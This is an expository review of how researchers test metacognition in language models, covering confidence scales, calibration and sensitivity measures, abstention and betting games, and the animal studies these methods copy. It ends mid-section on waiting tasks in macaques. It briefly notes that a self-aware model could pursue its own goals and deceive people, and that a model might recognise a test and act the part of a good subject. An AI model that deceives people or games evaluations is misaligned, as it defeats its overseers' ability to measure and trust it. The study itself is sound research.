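# Testing metacognition in language models with methods from animal research

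## What metacognition is and how it can be measured

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own cognitive states and use that information to control one's behavior. A student uses it when she notices that she hasn't understood a chapter and rereads it. In 1965 Josef Hart showed by experiment that people who cannot recall something can still judge reliably whether they will remember it, as Proust recounts in *Metacognition* (2025). The psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s. Psychologists later studied metacognition in animals, which cannot describe their mental states, by giving them other ways to show what they knew about themselves. Since 2025 researchers have adapted those experiments to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

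Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, put multiple-choice questions to several models in three ways. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In one run, the model had to choose between Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". In another, it saw the question again with its own answer and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third, it could choose a fifth option and pass. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct option, but every question had one, so passing was never the right answer to the question itself.

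The first run measures the model's accuracy, the second its confidence ratings, and the third how it uses its uncertainty to decide whether to answer or pass. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on the others. A model might answer well but rate itself almost certain every time, right or wrong, or it might give sensible ratings but pass at random. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but it passed on only 4% of the questions, and they left it out of the analysis. With so few passes, its choices could provide almost no evidence about whether it registered its own uncertainty. Ratings have a different weakness, because a model is trained on a great deal of human writing about being sure and unsure and can reproduce it.

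### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides the mind into an object-level, where remembering or reasoning happens, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of that activity. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, through which the meta-level starts, continues or stops something at the object-level. Either can exist alone. For example, Nelson and Narens described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no control over it. In the quiz example, monitoring would be registering that none of the four names stands out, and control would be choosing the fifth option because of it.

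Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much more metacognition requires. In Proust's account, one camp holds that uncertainty counts as metacognitive only if the subject forms a judgement about its own mind. The other camp accepts feelings of uncertainty, which infants and animals could have without any concept of a mind. But it takes those feelings to be conscious, and nobody can assume that a language model has conscious feelings. Research on models has no agreed definition either. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that authors often use the word for a model that merely reviews and revises its output. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, keeps to the older sense, the ability to monitor and control one's internal states, and measures it through the model's behaviour.

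Confidence can come from a first-order process, which deals with the question, or from a second-order process, which deals with the subject's own processing of the question. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out the consequences of this distinction mathematically. Suppose a person has to say whether a patch of dots is drifting left or right, and has an internal reading that is positive for right and negative for left. In a first-order account, that reading determines both the answer and the confidence. A large positive value gives a confident "right", and a value near zero gives a hesitant answer. In a second-order account, confidence draws on another, partly independent reading. The person combines this reading with the choice just made to infer whether that choice was correct, much as they would judge somebody else's answer.

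The two accounts differ on mistakes. On the first-order account, confidence in a two-way choice can never fall below 50%, because a person whose evidence favoured the other answer would have chosen it. To recognise an error, a person needs either fresh evidence after the choice or a second source of information about the process that made it. Much other behaviour fits both accounts. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, as the evidence got stronger, confidence rose on correct trials and fell on wrong ones under both accounts. Either account could likewise explain why a language model declines to answer hard questions.

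### What a subject can know about itself, and when

Knowing how confident one is in an answer is different from knowing what that answer would be. Ackerman contrasts models that "know that they know" with models that "know what they know". Someone with a name on the tip of the tongue has only the first kind of knowledge, because they are sure they know the name but can't produce it. The second kind matters when a task depends on anticipating one's own answer, which researchers call self-modelling. For example, someone retaking an old test might have a list of the questions they got wrong but no memory of what they wrote. To avoid repeating a mistake, they would have to work out what they would naturally say and then say something else.

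Nelson and Narens divided metacognitive judgements by timing into prospective ones, about a response still to come, and retrospective ones, about a response already made. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in 39 people who judged which of two circles held more dots, at a difficulty set to give about 71% correct. They rated their confidence after each choice, and before every fifth trial they also predicted how likely they were to get it right. The ratings followed the speed and accuracy of the choice just made, while the predictions depended on how confident the person had been over a longer run of earlier trials. Even so, people who were overconfident in one kind of judgement tended to be overconfident in the other.

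The parallel with models is loose, since these volunteers made their predictions before seeing the dots, whereas a model has at least read the question. But the lesson about design still applies. A model can use an answer as a clue when it rates that answer, but not when it must choose between answering and passing before it writes anything. A model that does well at one of these tasks may not do well at the other.

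### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which transforms long lists of numbers called activations, and the last layer yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. One trip through the stack is a forward pass. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

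$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the sampling temperature. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the next forward pass. At a temperature of 1, it draws at random from the unmodified probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and at zero the software always picks it. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at temperature 1, then at temperature 2 the first drops to about 0.47 and the others rise to about 0.18 each.

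A model that answers a multiple-choice question with a single digit does so in one forward pass. A model in "thinking" mode first writes out its reasoning, one pass per token, and that reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model gives it. Ackerman found that these models' final probabilities were so concentrated on one option that there was little variation left to analyse.

Text prediction is also only the first stage of training. In post-training, developers shape the model into an assistant, often by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. Liu and colleagues point out that this can change the model's probabilities, and therefore the link between its internal uncertainty and its behaviour.

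To measure confidence, Kumaran and colleagues read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4 immediately after the word "Answer:". A model counts as confident if it gives one digit a probability of 0.95, but not if its most likely digit gets only 0.3. Some companies do not release these probabilities, so for several such models Ackerman asked the same question repeatedly at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each answer instead. Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) averaged the logarithm of the probability over all the tokens of an answer, but warned that the result partly measures fluency, so a true answer in an unusual wording can score badly.

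The model never receives its own token probabilities as input. They are computed at the end of a forward pass, and only the chosen token goes into the next one. But they depend on the activations of earlier layers, which may well differ between a question with one strong candidate answer and a question with four weak ones. Ackerman's working assumption is that a model could have access to some such upstream correlate of the token probability. The token probability is then useful to an experimenter because it varies with that internal signal. Kumaran and colleagues support the assumption in part. They decoded the activations just before the answer and found more information about confidence there than in either the token probabilities or the model's ratings.

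### Putting numbers on confidence

Entropy condenses the probabilities over all the options into one number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Unlike the top probability alone, entropy takes account of how the doubt is spread across the options. With four options, it ranges from 0 bits for complete certainty to 2 bits when all four are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.36 bits, while 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 give about 0.88, although the top probability is the same.

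Calibration, which neither number measures, is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Analysts usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 80% confidence and 60 of 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, and the error is 5 points.

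Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a subject's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model can be well calibrated without it. Cacioli imagines a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Its calibration error is near zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to distrust. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe the reverse case, a subject who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. These ratings are very overconfident, but they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

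A common measure of sensitivity is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives three correct answers at confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong ones at 0.6 and 0.4. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Cacioli's model with its constant 90% confidence scores 0.5, while the subject with the 99% and 100% ratings scores a perfect 1. Ackerman found values between 0.5 and 0.75 for the top token probability in baseline runs, so even for an outside observer it was a moderate guide at best.

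AUROC also depends on how good the subject is at the task. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) give the extreme case of someone purely guessing between two options, who is right only by luck and so can't use self-knowledge to tell correct answers from errors. To correct for this dependence, they prefer meta-d′, which expresses the quality of a subject's confidence ratings as the task performance an ideal rater would need to produce them. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, the subject's actual ability to tell the two alternatives apart, gives an efficiency. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost when the subject rated its confidence.

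Servajean and Servajean applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, one of which was to detect whether a "the" was missing from a sentence. All the efficiencies were between 0.5 and 1. The method does not work for open questions, where the subject does not choose between two fixed alternatives. Cacioli applied it to open questions in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew the results after finding that the calculation pushes the ratio towards 1 regardless of how the model behaves.

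### Who is using the signal?

A model can score well on all the measures computed from token probabilities without acting on its uncertainty. An analyst can record the probabilities, confirm that they are well calibrated, and discard the answers below some threshold, even though the model answered every question. Cacioli ran an analysis of this kind on four small open models. Ranking them by how much their token probabilities revealed about correctness gave the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy improved when the least confident answers were dropped. With only four models, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. Even if the match holds generally, the analyst produces the improvement by discarding answers. Similarly, a teacher may be able to predict a pupil's mistakes from shaky handwriting that the pupil hasn't noticed.

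Cacioli uses a weaker definition of monitoring, which requires only that some internal signal separate right answers from wrong ones. This definition is convenient for comparing models, but it is so broad that a spam filter with reasonably accurate probabilities would count as monitoring itself. It also leaves out control, the half of metacognition that is involved when a model can choose to pass.

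Evidence that a model uses its own uncertainty has to come from a choice the model makes. Experimenters first ask questions with no option to pass, to estimate what the model knows. They then repeat the questions with that option and check whether the model passes more often where its baseline answer was wrong or its baseline entropy was high. This correlation alone is weak evidence. For example, long questions may be harder, and the model may have learned to pass on long questions. Passing would then correlate with error even if the model used no internal signal of uncertainty, and anyone who could see the questions could choose when to pass just as well.

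Analysts usually control for surface cues such as question length with partial correlation. They use length to predict both whether the model passes and its baseline uncertainty, subtract these predictions from the actual values, and correlate what remains. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that length explained almost all of the connection. Ackerman controlled for topic, the type of answer required, question length, the proportion of non-alphabetic characters and, where token probabilities were available, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This method removes only the effects of cues that the analyst has identified and measured, so the effect of any other cue remains in the result and cannot be distinguished from self-knowledge.

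## Why a model's statements about itself are weak evidence

Psychologists often rely on self-reports, which are statements about one's own state taken at their ordinary meaning, such as "I am 80% sure". Ackerman considers language models almost uniquely unsuited to giving trustworthy self-reports, and therefore designed tests that don't use them to find out whether a model registers its own uncertainty.

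### The argument from training data

A large model learns to predict a sizeable share of everything people have written, much of which describes what its writers knew, doubted or felt. Post-training then rewards replies that people find plausible and pleasing. A model trained this way can answer a question about its inner state by imitating similar passages from its training text. The reply may read like convincing introspection, but the model can produce it without any access to the state it describes.

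A model that cannot introspect would probably still answer questions about itself as a person would, because it learned from text in which people rarely say that they have no access to their internal states. Asked whether it knows the capital of Mongolia, it might say "yes" or "I think so". A model that can introspect might use the same words. If both models are equally likely to give that reply, it does not help an observer tell them apart. In Ackerman's baseline tests, models sometimes declined short-answer questions and usually explained that they did not know the answer. Ackerman excluded those trials and did not count the explanations as evidence of introspection.

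Philosophers have met this problem in the debate about machine consciousness. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) recounts that after Google's chatbot LaMDA produced text about being sentient, people quickly noticed that it was easy to get language models to say the opposite. The paper also describes a test by Susan Schneider and Ed Turner, which treats a compelling description of consciousness as some evidence for it, provided that the system was not trained on such descriptions, a condition that ordinary language models don't meet. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this difficulty the gaming problem. The training data contain so many markers of mental properties that the markers stop being reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model works like an actor and can play both a character that claims to be conscious and one that denies it.

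Developers also influence these statements. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, point out that human raters may reward or penalise what a model says about its own states. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses in training, that it inevitably shapes Claude's self-perception and has a commercial incentive that might affect how it does so. Anthropic also tells Claude in the document that Claude may be uncertain whether its introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it. If Claude then expresses that uncertainty to a user, the statement may be true, but one would also expect it from a model trained on the document.

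*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models tend to deny being sentient, and that classifiers trained to detect their underlying beliefs indicate that these denials are sincere. But a model can sincerely report what it believes about itself and still be wrong, so even a perfect lie detector would not make its self-reports reliable.

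A single statement by a model about itself is weaker evidence than a pattern across many statements. If, over hundreds of questions, a model's statements of uncertainty came mostly on the questions it got wrong, stock phrases alone would be unlikely to explain the pattern. Surface cues such as question length still could, but they could also explain a pattern in the model's choices.

### Giving a response a new meaning

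Ackerman's alternative depends on a definition of introspection. In this definition, an introspective representation combines a subject ("I"), an attitude such as knowing or believing, and one of the subject's own cognitive states, as in "I know where the dish is". The representation must have a real connection to that state, which excludes people's sincere explanations of their behaviour by cues they could not have used. The subject must also form the representation on the spot, since recalling a stored sentence about oneself takes no introspection. Finally, the subject must have access to the representation, which for Ackerman means being able to use it. Metacognition also requires control over the cognitive states.

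The definition also requires all this to happen internally, before any output. Otherwise a model could write an answer, read it back and judge itself as an outside observer would. Ackerman imagines a person who is asked whether they know where the dish is. They reply that it's in the cupboard, and only then conclude that they must have known. A listener could have concluded the same. Other researchers might object that a process spread over many tokens can still be introspective. Ackerman concedes that the condition partly reflects a limit of measurement, and now leans towards testing models both with and without written reasoning.

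In what Ackerman calls the "behavior-based approach", the experiment defines what a response means, whatever it usually means in English. Suppose a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and scores zero if it passes by outputting the letter T. If it has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, so a good player passes whenever $p$ is below one half. T does not mean "I don't know" in ordinary text, so the model can't succeed by imitating how people talk. It has to use whatever signal of uncertainty it has to choose an action it has only just learned about. The experimenter then compares its passes with its errors in the baseline run.

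A model might still solve any one such task from stored knowledge. Ackerman argues that this becomes exponentially less likely as the tasks become more varied. That would follow if every task needed its own stored rule, but a single rule, such as passing on questions about obscure topics, could work in many tasks. Experiments with many tasks therefore still need to control for surface cues.

Ackerman's other motive is safety. A system that can act on knowledge of its internal states is more worrying than one that can only talk about them, because it could pursue its own goals, compensate for its own ignorance and deceive people more effectively. It would also be harder to predict, because it would have information about itself that nobody else had. This is a reason to test behaviour even if self-reports turn out to be accurate. However, behavioural tests would miss any self-knowledge that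 a model had but could not use.

### How models use a confidence scale

Verbal confidence, the confidence a model states when asked, is the easiest self-report to check because researchers can compare it with whether the answer was correct. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number between 0 ("no confidence") and 100 ("absolute certainty") after each of about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and it answered 85% of the questions with that rating correctly.

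Dai and Wang then changed the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of five for 77% of its ratings, down from 94% on the standard scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings clustered near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

Dai and Wang found that every model scored higher on a version of metacognitive efficiency when it rated its confidence from 0 to 20 instead of on the standard scale. The score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. These values are not comparable with Servajean and Servajean's efficiencies, because Dai and Wang derived both parts of the ratio from the confidence ratings and included open mathematics problems. The clustering does not depend on that calculation.

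A model's preference for round numbers shows that a rating of 95 should not be read as a probability of 95%. It doesn't show that the model lacks access to its uncertainty, since scale design affects people's ratings too. The ratings were still informative, with AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88.

In a smaller study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured even higher AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for models from two families on 100 trivia questions. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different ratings could have changed these figures considerably. Meyer and colleagues also reworded the request for a rating, keeping its meaning, and had the models rate the same answers again. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 80%. An application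 that showed users only the answers above such a cutoff would show or hide those answers depending on how the request was worded.

Verbal confidence also agrees poorly with token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The correlation was 0.48 when both measures were averaged over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt, but question by question it averaged only 0.135. The ratings can therefore help identify which settings produce more confidence, but they are little help in identifying which answers to distrust within a given setting. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, had a higher average calibration error than base models (0.287 against 0.191). Prompts with cues such as criticism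 or approval inflated the ratings without bringing them closer to the token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues describe verbal confidence as a lossy channel from internal confidence to text. The low correlation might also arise because the ratings track something other than what token probabilities measure. The researchers allow for this possibility by not treating token probabilities as the true uncertainty.

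### What verbal confidence tracks

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested one candidate. In the first phase, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that anything would follow. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it or abstain. If it committed, a fictitious user would see the answer, and if it abstained, the user would see "I don't know". Kumaran calculated how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well they separated the answers that the model committed to from those it withheld. The measure of interest is the difference:

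$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Kumaran reasoned that a signal of correctness should predict abstention only about as well as it predicts correctness. The models' ratings predicted abstention better than correctness, by an average of 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, drawn from eight models. For calibrated token probabilities, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

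The difference could be positive even if the ratings contained only evidence about correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some cutoff, confidence predicts abstention perfectly, while correctness still depends partly on luck. To test this explanation, Kumaran took the four models that answered without written reasoning and removed from their ratings whatever the token probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49).

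This test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information about correctness in the ratings. The assumption is reasonable for those four models, because their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than their ratings did. It is weaker for reasoning models, where the ratings did better in four of the seven available comparisons.

A model's "90% sure" may therefore be closer to "I'll stand by this" than to "this is probably right". The rating depends on a real internal state, but not the one the words describe. Kumaran warns that the same could be true of other self-reports that researchers use as evidence of a model's internal states. Training may cause this mismatch by rewarding a confident or cautious style without tying it closely to correctness, though Kumaran did not test this.

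The result also shows that using a game to replace a rating with a choice does not ensure that the choice depends on whether the answer is correct. Ackerman prefers to measure behaviour such as choosing to abstain, but the models that answered without written reasoning abstained only 3 to 22 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

Work on how models produce their confidence ratings is more favourable to self-reports. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence only when asked. They gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break after the answer cannot reflect the request that comes later.

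Kumaran and colleagues swapped these activations between questions. Replacing the activations of a question with a high rating with those of a question with a low rating lowered its rating, and the opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings did not have these effects. With a shorter prompt, the researchers also blocked the flow of information to the position where the model produces its rating. Blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the line break changed up to 21%.

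The model apparently evaluated its answer before it was asked for a rating and retrieved that evaluation afterwards. The evaluation also seems to reflect more than fluency. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The ratings are therefore more than stock phrases from the training data. But Kumaran and colleagues describe the evaluation as a judgement of how well the answer fits the question, and a model might judge somebody else's answer the same way. They leave open whether the evaluation counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

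### A game move is also text

A language model can only output text, whether it is describing itself or playing a game, so developers can train it to pass or hedge just as they can train it to sound modest. Ackerman accepts that a model might have learned which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong and might use that knowledge in a game, but replies that models from several developers succeed, and that they do equally well on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have prepared them for. Neither point rules out this explanation, because developers use similar training methods and obscurity is itself a surface cue. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) lists other sources of false success, including habits tied to a particular prompt template or benchmark.

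A model's choices can also be as uninformative as its statements about itself. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 test items. After most answers, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli then screened these choices with six indices adapted from clinical personality tests, in which psychologists check for careless or distorted answers before interpreting the results.

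Four models failed the screening. Qwen 80B Think kept 97% of its wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions to keep an answer were almost uncorrelated with correctness (−0.001). DeepSeek-R1 tended to withdraw right answers and keep wrong ones, giving a correlation of −0.80. It withdrew 37% of its right answers while also betting that they were correct. Among the other 16 models, the correlation averaged 0.18 and was significantly positive in 14.

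Cacioli agrees with sceptics that trained policies produce these decisions, and does not claim that the decisions involve introspection. The screening only establishes whether a model's choices contain information about individual answers. It should come first in any game, since a model that always bets provides no usable evidence. Cacioli's options also keep their English meanings, so a model could choose "withdraw" simply because it suits a cautious character. Arbitrary symbols make this imitation harder, but a model can still apply a learned policy after reading what they mean.

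### The case for keeping self-reports

People's reports about themselves are unreliable too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that people often make up explanations for their behaviour, and that research on human metacognition is full of negative results. Scientists still use self-reports, and Perez and Long cite a survey in which consciousness researchers trusted subjective reports more than behavioural or neural measures of conscious perception. Perez and Long argue that fallible reports can still be informative, and that behavioural tests may be especially unreliable for AI systems, which learn to mimic human behaviour.

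Researchers generally assume that people can introspect to some extent, and argue about how accurately, but whether a language model can introspect at all is in question. One test in *AwarenessBench* (2026) gives models 18 questions from a metacognition questionnaire for humans. The paper gives two reasons for this: people with poor metacognition have little access to their own states, and a shared format allows direct comparison. But a model could score highly just by using what it has read about reflective people to pick the answers they would give.

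Perez and Long accept that the self-reports of existing models were spurious, and propose training to improve them. Developers would train a model on many questions about itself with answers they can verify, such as how likely it is to solve a given problem, while limiting incentives to make particular claims about its inner states. They would then check whether its accuracy extends to new kinds of questions, whether its reports are consistent across contexts and similar models, and whether its internal activity supports them. Earlier researchers had trained models to state how likely their answers were to be correct. It is unknown whether this skill would extend to states that nobody can verify, and *Agentic Large Language Models* considers current models far from achieving this.

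Self-reports are more useful when the experimenter knows the correct answer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews studies in which models could sometimes describe rules they had learned only implicitly, and studies that asked models to detect concepts injected into their activations. It also warns that a model may appear to know itself without having access to its internal states. In one study, a model's advantage in reporting on itself largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for similarity between the models.

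The best arguments for using verbal confidence are practical. It gives a graded value for every question, where a game gives only a yes or no, and it is available even when a company does not release token probabilities. In reasoning models, whose final token probabilities reveal little, it may be the better guide. An experimenter can also collect ratings and choices on the same questions and see which track the model's errors more closely. The experimenter then treats the self-report as one measurement to check against others, and gives no special weight to its ordinary meaning.

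### What research on animals offers

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that AI researchers should borrow methods from comparative cognition, the study of animal minds. They start from the premise that cognition might arise in systems with very different structures. Tests designed for humans can then miss an ability that a system has, or appear to show one that it lacks.

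Dogs illustrate the first mistake. In early studies, an experimenter put a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there, and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the moving container had distracted them, and other tests suggested that they could. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language models' trouble with large sums. A model reads common numbers such as 100 as single tokens, which makes it hard to line up the digits of longer numbers. When researchers reduce this problem, models do much better.

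Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s, is a famous example of the second mistake. He appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from his owner. Image-recognition systems can also seem more capable than they are. They can match or exceed human accuracy on ordinary photographs but fail when the photographs are changed in ways too small for a person to see, because they rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

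Both mistakes are possible in tests of metacognition. A model that never skips a question may still register its uncertainty, and a model that skips the right questions may be responding only to their length, much as Hans responded to his owner. The argument of Voudouris and colleagues supports designs that check for both mistakes, though they offer no new data on metacognition. *Just aware enough* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should assess abilities with tasks suited to the system and not rely on a single task.

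The analogy with animals has limits. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that artificial agents can explain, persuade and apologise in human language, and that safety tuning, system instructions and tool access can substantially change how they appear in a test. A researcher can usually find out what a laboratory monkey has learned about a task, but a language model may have read published accounts of the experiments that a test copies. Arbitrary response symbols don't hide the test's purpose, so a model might recognise it and imitate a subject that knows when to pass.

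## How metacognition is tested in animals

In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues published the first report of metacognition in an animal. A dolphin heard a tone and pressed the left paddle if the tone was 2,100 hertz, or the right paddle if it was lower. The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 hertz. The experimenters then added a third paddle, which replaced the current tone with an easy one. The dolphin pressed it mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz.

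Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, gives four criteria for showing metacognition through behavior:

1. The subject does something that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency.
2. Its accuracy or efficiency varies.
3. The subject also does something else, such as skipping a question, from which an observer can infer monitoring or control.
4. The experimenter checks whether the two behaviors are correlated, ideally by manipulating what the subject knows.

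The dolphin met all four criteria, but it might have done so without registering any uncertainty, by learning that tones in a certain range rarely earned food. Hampton therefore distinguishes private mechanisms from public ones. People asked whether they remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book use a private mechanism, because only they can search their memory. If they are asked whether they could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, they can rely on public information, such as their general expertise, and a friend could predict their success about as well. Animals can't report which kind of information they used, so researchers have to rule out the public kinds by experiment.

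### Declining a memory test

Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys became the standard design. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test. In the test, it had to pick out the picture it had seen. It earned a favorite food if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. Declining the test always earned a less attractive food. On other trials, the monkey had to take the test.

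These forced tests provide a baseline for the tests the monkey chooses to take. Suppose a monkey forgets half the pictures, and scores 90% when it remembers and 30% when it has forgotten. It will score 60% on the forced tests. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will score 90% on the tests it chooses to take. If it declines at random, it will score 60% on both kinds of test.

Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. They also declined the test more often after longer delays, and nearly always declined when the experimenter had shown no picture. Shea and Heyes (2009) cautiously interpreted the results as evidence that at least one macaque can use knowledge about its own memory to predict its success.

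In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) used the same comparison for a more complex kind of memory. Six monkeys saw five pictures in a row, drawn from a set of 6,000, and then had to choose which of two had come first. A right answer earned two food pellets, a wrong answer earned none and led to a time-out, and declining the test earned one pellet. On a third of the trials, the monkeys could not decline. They made more mistakes when the two pictures had appeared close together in the sequence, and they declined more of those tests. They were again more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take.

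With only two pictures to choose from, a monkey that guessed earned one pellet on average, the same as if it declined, but declining let it avoid the risk of a time-out. A monkey that remembered the order earned about one pellet less by declining.

### Betting on an answer

Wagering lets an animal answer every question and then express its confidence. In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006) tested macaques that had already learned to bet on their perceptual judgements. In the new task, a monkey saw six pictures, then a screen of nine that included one of the six. It touched the picture it thought it had seen and, before learning whether it was right, chose between two bets. The high-risk bet won three tokens for a right answer and lost three for a wrong one. The low-risk bet always won one token. The monkeys could exchange tokens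 for food.

The high-risk bet wins three tokens if the answer is right and loses three if it is wrong, while the alternative is one certain token. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, the high-risk bet earns $3p - 3(1-p) = 6p - 3$ tokens on average, which is more than one token when $p$ is above two thirds. The monkeys chose the high-risk bet more often after right answers than after wrong ones, although they had learned to bet while doing a different kind of task. In a second experiment, they also learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

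Morgan and colleagues (2014) studied bets that macaques placed before and after a memory test. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) includes this among the studies in which monkeys expressed confidence accurately when they could not also answer the question. An animal that bets before the test cannot use clues from taking it, but can still use clues from what it has just studied.

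### Looking before choosing

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter (2001) tested whether apes and young children look for information when they lack it. The experimenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a barrier. The subject could choose only one tube, but could first bend down and look through them. Chimpanzees, orangutans and children usually chose at once if they had seen the experimenter hide the food, and looked first if they had not.

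*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020) points out that this design requires little training and that the experimenter knows what the animal has seen. In a memory test, the experimenter can only estimate what the animal remembers, based on how often it makes mistakes.

Later experiments count against the simpler possibility that apes look around until they see food and then take it. Apes that could use sound to locate food looked less often after an experimenter shook the tube so that the food rattled. When looking took more effort, apes cut back sharply on unnecessary looks but still looked when they hadn't seen where the food went.

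In another recent experiment, O'Madagain and colleagues gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence. The chimpanzees chose the larger of two rewards inside boxes with windows. The experimenter then rotated the boxes to show the rewards through other windows, which had lenses that changed the rewards' apparent sizes. When the new view contradicted their choice, the chimpanzees looked in from the top before making a final decision. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not.

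### Waiting or moving for a reward

An animal can also show confidence by how long it will wait for a reward after answering. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022), four macaques made judgements about images or about their memory of when something happened. After each judgement, the monkey had to keep its hand on the screen for an unpredictable time to qualify for a reward.

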